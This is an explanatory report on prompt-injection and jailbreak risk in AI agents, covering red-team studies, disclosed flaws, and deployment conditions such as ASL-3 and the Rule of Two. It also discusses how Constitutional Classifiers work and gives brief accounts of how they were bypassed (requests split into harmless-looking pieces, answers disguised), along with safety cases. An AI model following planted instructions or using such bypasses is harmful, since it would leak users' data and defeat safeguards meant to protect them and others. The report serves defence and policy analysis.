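Developers often harden a model by training it on attacks that have worked, and vendors often cite how many thousands they used. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests this number is a poor guide to how well the training works. Researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with new attacks on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable.

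The copy trained on the larger collection of attacks did worse than the other copy in three of the four setups the researchers tried. At worst, attackers hijacked it in 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers attribute this to the attack tool finding one trick and then rewording it thousands of times. They built a training system that rewards the tool for finding new techniques, and standard attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks. These rates do not carry over to commercial agents, because the models were small and the researchers chose tasks that were vulnerable.

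A wider survey in June, the AI Risk Quadrant, covered 100 commercial and public agents. The assessors placed 11% of them in a group with many ways for attackers to reach them and strong defences to match. An agent with few routes for attack would fall outside that group however safe it was. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) misreported the 11% in its headline as the share of agents that survived a single hostile document. The assessors also rated how much damage each agent could do if an attacker took control, and coding and computer-use agents came out as the riskiest.

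### Attacks in the real world

Most of the incidents that journalists cited in 2026 were demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four from July. In one, the firm Manifold Security showed that Claude for Chrome did not check whether clicks were real, so any other extension in a user's browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Anthropic's browser tests would not have caught this flaw, because they measure attacks hidden in web pages.

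Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. An attacker could make the assistant leak confidential data by sending a single email containing hidden text, without the recipient clicking anything. Cross also reports two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's software for building agents, that could let an injection run unauthorised code. Microsoft disclosed them in May 2026. These were serious weaknesses in real products, but their discovery does not show that anyone was harmed.

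Some of the other evidence in these articles is about different crimes. Cross mentions the $40 million theft from Step Finance but acknowledges that it did not involve an AI agent. Tech Times cites an AI agent that broke into more than 600 firewalls, but that agent was the attacker's own tool. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are building tools to inject instructions into other people's agents, which is a better sign of what may be coming.

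A company also needs to know how often its users' agents will encounter a hostile page, which laboratory tests cannot measure. Zhang and colleagues came closer by counting hidden commands in real CVs, but the rate in CVs is a poor guide to the rate in web pages or email.

### The effect of repeated attempts

The two examples that follow use invented numbers. Suppose that each attempt to hijack an agent has a 0.5% chance of success. Write *p* for that chance and *k* for the number of attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

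1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.005, the attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 99% chance in 1,000. The chance passes 50% at the 139th try. To keep the chance below 5% over 1,000 tries, the company would have to reduce *p* to about 0.00005, a hundredth of its starting value.

Real attempts are rarely independent. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.8 with safeguards, 2.09% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, 200 tries should have produced at least one success in about 98.5% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 37.5%. Some scenarios were easy to attack, while in most, all 200 tries failed. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the chance that repeated attempts will succeed against a particular task.

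Persistence still helps attackers a good deal. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Weighing losses against benefits

Suppose that one million people use a browser agent, which saves them time worth $50 million a year in total, and that each user's agent opens two hostile pages a year. If 0.5% of these attacks succeed, attackers hijack 10,000 agents a year. If each hijack costs $200, perhaps for a fraudulent purchase, the yearly loss is $2 million. On these numbers, launching looks clearly worthwhile, and the benefit would still exceed the loss if the success rate were ten times higher.

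But suppose one hijack in 1,000 costs $5 million because the agent had access to a company's payments or client records. Ten such cases a year cost $50 million, which cancels the whole benefit. With the ordinary losses included, the product's total harm exceeds its benefit by about $2 million.

A loss of $5 million is plausible. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million. That average probably reflects incidents serious enough for a company to investigate, so it should not be applied to every hijack.

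The result depends mostly on how common the severe cases are. If they make up one hijack in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the product has a net benefit of about $43 million. Attack tests are far too small to measure that rate. In the example, a severe hijack happens once in every 200,000 hostile pages, while Anthropic's test of Opus 4.8 involved 1,290 attempts. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that all were in low-severity scenarios, but 29 attacks are too few to estimate how often a one-in-a-thousand case occurs.

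The company has more control over how much damage a hijacked agent can do. If it prevented the agent from making payments above $1,000, it would remove some of the $5 million cases without making the model harder to fool. Limits on access to client records would remove others. In this example, such limits would reduce losses more than halving the attack success rate would, because halving the rate would still leave about $26 million a year in losses.

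### Correlated failures, attackers' incentives and third parties

The loss calculation gives a yearly average, but losses in some years could be far higher. All one million agents run on the same model, so an attack that works on one may work on many. Anthropic makes this point about a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. In the extreme case, every attack works either on all the agents or on none. Attackers might then hijack no agents for 199 years and succeed on all two million hostile pages in the 200th. The average would still be 10,000 hijacks a year, but in that one year ordinary losses would come to about $400 million and severe cases to $10 billion, which could bankrupt the company before it had compensated anyone.

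The example also assumes that the number of hostile pages stays the same, but attackers respond to what they can earn. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 agents to open a page for each hijack, so the attack is profitable if one hijack brings in more than 200 times the cost of getting one agent to the page. Adding payments to an agent makes each hijack more valuable, so more attackers will try. A small number of attacks before launch is therefore weak evidence about the number afterwards. Attackers will also target users with more to steal, which makes severe cases more common.

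Some of the losses fall on people who never chose the product. An agent that leaks its user's inbox also exposes everyone who wrote to that user. The damage can also spread. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers, working in simulated environments, found injections that made an agent copy the malicious instructions into its email replies, files and Slack messages, where other agents could read them. The people who receive those messages get none of the $50 million in saved time. Subtracting total losses from total benefits treats the users' gains as if they made up for other people's losses, and a company that counts only its customers' losses leaves those people out.

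## What forms can a deployment condition take?

A deployment condition constrains a company only if it specifies in advance what counts as secure, who tests the system and how many attacks the testers may try. A promise to launch an email agent only once it is "secure against prompt injection" would commit the company to very little, because the company could decide all of these things afterwards.

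### The parts of a condition

A complete condition has six parts:

- The trigger is the event that brings the condition into force, such as giving an agent a new tool.
- The requirement is what has to be true before launch.
- The evidence is the test or argument that shows whether the company has met the requirement.
- The decision-maker is the person or body that judges the evidence.
- The interim rule covers what the company may do until it meets the requirement.
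- The amendment rule covers who may change the condition, and how.

A gap in any of these lets the company avoid the others. A strict requirement provides little protection if the manager whose bonus depends on the launch also judges the evidence, or if the company can rewrite the requirement the night before the launch.

### Requirements from strict to loose

The strictest condition requires the company to remove the cause of the flaw. For SQL injection, such a rule would require parameterised queries. Narrow products such as the CV sorter can meet a similar rule for planted instructions, but general agents cannot.

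A looser requirement allows deployment despite the flaw if the attack success rate does not exceed a set maximum. The rule has to specify the tasks, the attacker, the number of tries and the unit of counting, because the result can depend on these choices. With its safeguards on, Claude Opus 4.8 would have passed Anthropic's browser test under a 1% limit if the rule counted attempts (0.5%) but failed if it counted environments (3.9%). Under the same limit, Claude Fable 5.1 would have passed in the browser but failed on coding tasks, where the attacker had 200 tries at each scenario. Low limits also require large tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes.

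A third approach restricts which features an agent may combine, without making the model harder to fool. In 2025 Willison used the name "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker plants an instruction in the content, and the agent fetches the data and sends it out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three features.

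Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

One deployment condition requires supervision, such as a person's approval, if an agent's task involves reading untrusted content, accessing private data and sending messages. An email agent normally does all three, since it reads strangers' messages in a mailbox full of private ones and sends replies. To comply, the company deploying it could hide messages from unknown senders from the agent, hide the rest of the mailbox, or make the agent ask before it sends anything.

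Engineers can check whether an agent follows the Rule of Two by looking at its list of permissions, which is much easier than measuring an attack rate. But as Willison objected soon after Meta published the rule, an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. For example, an agent that reads web pages and edits files, but has no private data, could follow a planted instruction to delete the files.

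A staged release requires less before launch. The company starts with a small group of users and expands if few attacks succeed. This reveals common problems but provides little evidence about rare ones. At the rates in the earlier browser example, which led to ten severe hijacks a year among a million users, a year-long pilot with 1,000 users would have about ten hijacks and about a 1% chance of a severe one. Attackers also have less reason to target a small pilot.

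The loosest condition is a warning to users. It requires no evidence about the flaw, and it leaves users to judge a risk that the company may struggle to measure. It also doesn't protect people who wrote the emails in a user's inbox, because they never see the warning.

### A condition for an email agent

A single condition can combine several of these requirements. The following example, with invented numbers, is for an agent that can read a user's mailbox and draft replies:

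1. Trigger: the company wants the agent to send messages without the user's approval. The condition applies again whenever the company changes the model or adds a tool.
2. Requirement: once the agent has opened a message from outside the user's organisation, ordinary code stops it from writing to anyone except that message's sender, and from attaching files or quoting other messages. In addition, attackers may succeed in no more than two of 100 test scenarios.
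3. Evidence: an outside firm that knows the defences attacks the finished product, with 200 tries at each scenario. The company publishes the number of scenarios in which any attempt worked.
4. Decision-maker: the head of security, who does not report to the product team, judges the results in writing. The chief executive may delay a launch that the head of security has approved but may not approve one that the head of security has refused.
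5. Interim rule: the agent drafts replies, and the user approves the exact text and recipient of each one.
6. Amendment rule: the company gives 60 days' public notice before it loosens any part. If an attack gets private data out of a customer's mailbox, the agent goes back to drafting within a day.

The company can meet this condition without fixing the flaw. The limits in code confine the damage from a successful injection, and the test checks whether attackers can get around them. Some risk remains even if the agent passes. If attackers succeed in two of 100 randomly chosen scenarios, their true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A sender could also trick the agent into making a foolish promise, since the agent can still reply to that sender. The interim rule relies on users to check drafts, and they may tire of doing so. But an outsider could tell whether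 the company had kept to the condition.

### If-then commitments

The most developed deployment conditions are if-then commitments, which come from efforts to prevent catastrophes. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, the developer will have mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or even development if they are not ready.

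In Karnofsky's main example, the conditions apply once a model could coach a malicious person through building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The threshold might be a better than 10% chance of success for someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. The developer could then deploy the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such help. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it could not do both, it should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

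Nobody can test this trigger directly, because the experiment would involve building the weapon. Developers use easier tests instead, such as questions about laboratory work. If a model fails an easier test, it probably can't do the harder task. If it passes, the developer learns much less, so Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that a model is close to the threshold.

Conditional promises are also easier to agree on. Someone who thinks the dangerous capability is decades away gives up little by promising safeguards for it, while someone who expects it next year gets a commitment that will soon matter. This doesn't work for prompt injection, because the flaw already exists in products on sale and any condition would be a burden from the first day.

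### How companies adopted them

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing if a model's capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards. The next level up at the time, ASL-3, applied to models that could substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm. For that level, the policy already promised maximum response times for dealing with jailbreaks.

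Anthropic revised the policy several times before rewriting it in 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes, and one of them shows how an amendment rule can work. The first version required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic ran one round three days late, disclosed the lapse, and then lengthened the interval to six months. Its argument that rushing made the tests worse may well be right, but Anthropic was relaxing a requirement it had failed to meet.

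OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk and allowed the company to deploy only those that scored medium or below after mitigation. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

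Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision and accepts any residual risk. The board may reverse that decision. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

### Do these frameworks cover prompt injection?

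OpenAI's 2025 framework does not mention prompt injection, and its definitions exclude most of the harm that injections cause. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the browser example, losses were only about $10 billion even in the year when every attack worked. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Emptying an inbox or a bank account does not meet this condition, because criminals could do both long before then.

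A prompt injection could still fall under the framework in an extreme case, because OpenAI's safeguards against a model that causes severe harm by itself also apply when an adversary has subverted the model. The framework would cover an attacker who used planted text to turn a highly capable hacking agent against a power grid, but not one who hijacked a shopping assistant.

The other two early frameworks also focus on catastrophe. Google DeepMind's, as Karnofsky describes it, covers capability levels at which models may pose severe risks. Anthropic's list of changes to its policy, up to version 3.3 in May 2026, includes new thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research but none for prompt injection. Anthropic and OpenAI measure injection attacks and publish the results, but these frameworks set no attack success rate that would stop a launch.

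Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit a few discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many smaller incidents. He argues that such risks may be too hard to anticipate, so it may be best to watch for trouble and react. Much of the harm from prompt injection builds up this way, but his reason applies less to it because developers have known about the problem for years.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard for jailbreaks

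Jailbreaks provide the best test so far of a deployment condition tied to an unfixed flaw. When Karnofsky described if-then commitments in 2024, he noted that preventing jailbreaks was an open problem that researchers might not solve by any given date. Anthropic had nevertheless made protection against jailbreaks a condition of releasing its most capable models.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards triggered by a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and the company could no longer rule it out. It launched the model in May 2025 with the ASL-3 protections and said it might withdraw them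 if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

Anthropic's safeguards had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. Under seven criteria, Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, test them with red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), repair breaches promptly, monitor the system, vet any users with reduced safeguards, and cover models running on partners' platforms. The red-team criterion required evidence that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, but it did not specify a number of hours or a pass mark.

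That left Anthropic to decide what "robust" meant. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets the word as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledges that others might read the standard more strictly. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. Anthropic expected people to be able to find a highly effective one online on at most one day in every five to ten. It would still consider the condition met if one were available on about 73 days a year, the upper end of that range.

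The focus is on universal jailbreaks because Anthropic assumed that a novice would need detailed answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. If a weapon requires 20 such answers and each request has an independent 60% chance of success, an attacker would get all 20 only about once in 27,000 attempts at the whole project. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the method that gets one answer will probably get the others too.

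### How the classifiers work

Anthropic met the condition mainly with Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate AI models that check what goes into and comes out of Claude. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds them:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics. High-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and buying restricted chemicals is not.
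2. A language model writes many examples of both kinds. Software then translates and rewords them, and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques.
3. Researchers train one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge answers.
4. In use, the second classifier updates its verdict with every token that Claude produces, and stops the answer if the score passes a limit.

These classifiers mitigate the flaw but leave Claude itself just as vulnerable to jailbreaks, so an attack that also evades the classifiers still works. Anthropic therefore added slower checks on past conversations, rewards of up to $26,000 for people who reported universal jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the classifiers after a breach. In one test of this procedure, retraining on earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, although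 Anthropic warned that deploying one could take days.

### Red-team results and refusals

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 who actively participated spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

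The team then built a version that used less compute and had a much lower refusal rate. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone, and increased compute use by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of testing were done on the earlier version, although people sometimes quote them alongside the newer version's low refusal rate.

In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of them got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cited this challenge as evidence when it activated ASL-3, but warned that the classifiers it was deploying were smaller and might be less robust than the ones in the challenge.

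*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the original two-classifier design produced four universal jailbreaks. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces, and others got Claude to disguise its answer. The researchers then built a classifier that reads the question and answer together, and reduced the computation it needed by using a simple check on Claude's internal activity to pick out suspicious conversations.

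| System | Testing | Universal jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, Sharma and colleagues | About 4,720 hours by invited attackers | None | About 44% |
| Cheaper version, Sharma and colleagues | Automated attacks | None | 0.38 percentage points more than without it |
| Two-classifier design, Cunningham and colleagues | 695,000 attempts | Four | 0.073% |
| Intermediate design, Cunningham and colleagues | 569,000 attempts | None in the reward programme, but outside experts found some | 0.036% |
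| Final design, Cunningham and colleagues | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts | None | 0.050% |

The safeguard needed less computing power once Anthropic had to run it in a real product, and the final design uses about a thirtieth as much as the two-classifier design. The evidence on robustness is less clear. Outside experts with automated tools broke the intermediate design after participants in the reward programme had failed, so the lack of a universal jailbreak against the final design may partly reflect who tested it.

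### Later breaches

In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported an attack that, for each of three Claude models, got past the deployed classifiers on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology questions and reduced capability by less than 5%. Anthropic's 2025 case for its safeguards had relied partly on the premise that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

A month later, the US government acted in response to another jailbreak of Anthropic's models. Willison noted that Anthropic had described it as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal". If so, it was not the kind of failure the ASL-3 safeguards were mainly meant to prevent. The government evidently cared about a kind of breach that Anthropic had given less weight.

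The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to Claude through those platforms. Red-team results for the public product give no assurance about access routes where the safeguard is switched off.

### Did the condition change what Anthropic did?

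Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from February 2026, he writes that Anthropic would not have become as robust to these jailbreaks without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Other teams then had to build them into the product, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, rule on requests for exemptions and get partners to run the same checks. Most of these people had other priorities, and a public goal backed by leadership made it harder for them to put the work off.

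Publishing the evidence also helped. When staff proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next safeguards report.

Karnofsky helped to invent the policy he is judging, but he has also changed and questioned it. He led the 2026 rewrite, which dropped the old policy's implied promise to pause unilaterally, and he is unsure whether the work on jailbreaks was worth the effort. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high. One commenter on the post disputes that the work was a success, estimating that anyone can jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay someone who was spending months on a weapon. The commenter admits to having given the question only about five hours' thought. This objection is about how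 much the safeguards reduced the risk, so Karnofsky could still be right that the rule caused the work.

Outside tests fit his account. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak its way to help with biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Protection was therefore strongest in an area that company frameworks cover. Davies attributes such gains in protection to investment in engineering, since more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Companies may also have worked hardest on biological misuse because they feared an attack, with or without a written condition.

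Having a framework does not guarantee that a company's models will resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares the cost of jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost far less. Google's framework had included a similar weapons threshold since 2024, but the original version, unlike Anthropic's, did not tie that threshold to specific safeguards and let the company choose them case by case.

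### Which requirements drive work

Karnofsky concludes that a condition motivates best when its target is "ambitious but achievable". The jailbreak requirement met that description. The security half of ASL-3, which covered theft of the model's weights, was less clear. Some staff thought it required protection even against sophisticated employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude such insiders.

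The next level, ASL-4, appeared to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development or nearly doing so. The work lost its urgency. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the threshold, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

A rule that a general email agent must be immune to prompt injection would probably have the same effect, because the team could not meet it and would have a strong incentive to argue that it did not apply. An engineering team can, however, limit what the agent may send and to whom.

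The classifiers themselves would be harder to copy for an email agent. They detect a narrow range of content that few honest users need, so Anthropic could block it while refusing only about one request in 2,000. But a planted instruction to forward an invoice looks much like a real one, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block ordinary work. The weapons threat also assumes an attacker who needs dozens of good answers, so a defence that sometimes fails still hinders them, whereas someone who wants an email agent to leak a password reset code needs to succeed only once.

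## What must a safety case show when the flaw remains?

Whether an attack success rate is low enough for launch depends on what the agent can do, who will attack it and what happens when an attack works. A 0.5% rate may be acceptable for a browser agent that can only compare prices, but not for one that can move a user's savings. To get from the test result to a launch decision, a company needs an argument that covers all three factors. Safety engineers call this argument, together with its evidence, a safety case.

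### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump, where the top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The engineers take "routine use" to mean the use set out in the user's guide, and "adequately safe" to mean that every hazard has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. They then split the claim into three smaller ones, about low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection, and keep splitting until a test or an analysis can support each claim directly.

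The logic of a safety case comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in the 1950s how people argue for conclusions they cannot prove. Data support a claim only through a warrant, which is a reason to think the data bear on the claim. For a browser agent, the data might be a red team's low success rate, and the claim might be that criminals will rarely succeed. The warrant is that the red team was at least as capable as the criminals. If it was less capable, the test result may be accurate but doesn't support the claim.

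A safety case's top claim can allow for some remaining risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety engineers usually try to eliminate a hazard first and, if they can't, make it less likely or less severe. A named "risk owner" then either accepts the residual risk or spends more on reducing it. Under the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule, the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

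A company with an unfixed flaw can therefore argue that attacks rarely succeed, that successful attacks do limited damage, and that staff will notice them quickly and can then contain or undo the harm.

### From nuclear power to AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Hawkins traces the idea to a series of disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Aviation, defence and the railways also adopted safety cases. The railway standard EN 50129 requires one, as Hobbs notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015).

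Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic the same year, and its researchers have since published outline cases that build on Clymer's work. One makes an "inability" argument that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to help with serious cyberattacks. Once a model has the dangerous skill, its developer needs a "control" argument that the safeguards will work. Google DeepMind makes the same division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where it aims to show before deployment that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low". The company already knows that prompt injection attacks can work, so it needs a control argument for them.

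### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

The most detailed public example for safeguards is about jailbreaks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine an AI assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer's top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. It supports the claim as follows:

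1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid red-teamers try to get answers. The developer records how many answers each of them has obtained after a given amount of time.
3. The developer adjusts these times for safeguards that it tests separately. It does not ban red-teamers' accounts, for example, but adds the time that a real attacker would lose by getting round a ban.
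4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without the assistant and with an unguarded one.
5. The developer slows the unguarded curve down. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those answers takes a further *E*(*r*) days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.
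6. The developer multiplies attempts per year by damage per success and by the average chance of success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that ten people a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion of damage. Half of them give up after 30 days and half after 90. An assistant without safeguards would give them a 2% chance of success after 10 days, 10% after 30 and 20% after 90. The red team finds that getting each day's worth of answers takes two extra days of jailbreaking, so the same progress takes three times as long.

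| Situation | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | $250 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 10% | 20% | $1.5 billion |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 10% | $600 million |

With safeguards, the assistant adds $350 million a year to the expected damage, compared with $1.25 billion without them. This would be within a $500 million limit, even though the attackers in this example get past the safeguards every time they try. The safeguards reduce the damage because getting past them takes time that the attackers are not willing to spend.

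A universal jailbreak would remove that delay, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate one appearing after launch. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because novices still need time to do the rest of the work. The developer promises to respond within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say the one-month deadline is arbitrary. They also leave harms that happen quickly, or that need only a few requests, as an open problem. Hijacking a browser agent is one of these harms, since one planted instruction can work in seconds. A safety case for a browser agent therefore has to depend much more on limiting the damage.

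### A case for a browsing agent

Suppose a company wants to launch an agent that shops online for one million users. The agent logs in to one shop at a time and cannot open the user's email or bank account. It pays with a card with a $200 monthly limit, and every payment goes through after a 24-hour delay. The numbers are again invented.

**Top claim:** over the next 90 days, planted instructions will cost users no more than $1 million in expected losses.

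1. **Hijacks are rare.** Attackers will hijack no more than 5,000 agents. *Evidence:* a scan of pages that pilot users visited suggests that agents will open about 500,000 hostile pages in that time. An outside red team that knew the defences succeeded in four of 1,000 attempts, which puts the true rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent.
2. **The damage is limited.** One hijack costs a user at most $200. *Evidence:* engineers took direct control of the agent's tools, as if they had already fooled the model, and could not exceed the limit.
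3. **Detection is fast.** Staff will notice a new attack within a day. *Evidence:* they noticed 19 of 20 test attacks in time, without knowing when to expect them.
4. **Recovery is possible.** Staff can switch off purchases for all users within an hour and cancel payments that are still waiting. *Evidence:* a timed drill.

The weakest claim is that hijacks are rare. It depends on how skilled attackers are and how many hostile pages they set up, and they will decide both after seeing the product. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that although a published defence against injection did well in controlled tests, those tests do not establish that an agent will resist injection when it keeps retrieving hostile content.

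Suppose the claim is badly wrong, and an attacker buys advertising space and reaches 100,000 agents in one day with an injection that always works. That puts $20 million at stake, far more than the $1 million estimate. But the payments wait 24 hours, so staff who notice in time can cancel most of them. Even if nobody notices and the attacker reaches every user, the card limit caps the loss at $200 million in a month. This cap holds however easily attackers fool the model, so a cautious company would check before launching that it could refund that much.

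The company can refund lost money, but it couldn't take back a user's address and past orders if a hijacked agent sent them to an attacker. The company could hide past orders from the agent. If the agent needs them, the safety case should list the possible leak as a residual risk and name the person who accepts it.

*SafeHarness* (2026) describes software that could help limit an agent's actions and recover from failures. In one demonstration, an agent under attack tried to delete a protected directory and email its contents to an outsider. Rules outside the model blocked each attempt, and the software recorded a checkpoint the system could return to. This shows how the mechanism works, but a company would still need evidence that attackers cannot get round it.

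### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce.

Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books), he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturers had written the safety case, and almost nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft knew it existed. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the manufacturers had left 40% of the risks without a proper resolution, including the one that destroyed XV230. He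 wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety, but he still called them "invaluable".

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is more critical. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She argues that people who start from the conclusion that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports it and ignore the rest. Hawkins lists two further problems she identified: companies often write the case after they have finished the design, too late for it to change the design much, and they may treat it as paperwork.

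Leveson prefers regulators to require a specific process rather than a safety case. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to an engineers' mailing list, she argued that a company following such a process does not choose which evidence to show the regulator, so confirmation bias does not arise. A reply on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, disagreed. It described companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reported seeing no systematic bias in the assessors who worked with safety cases.

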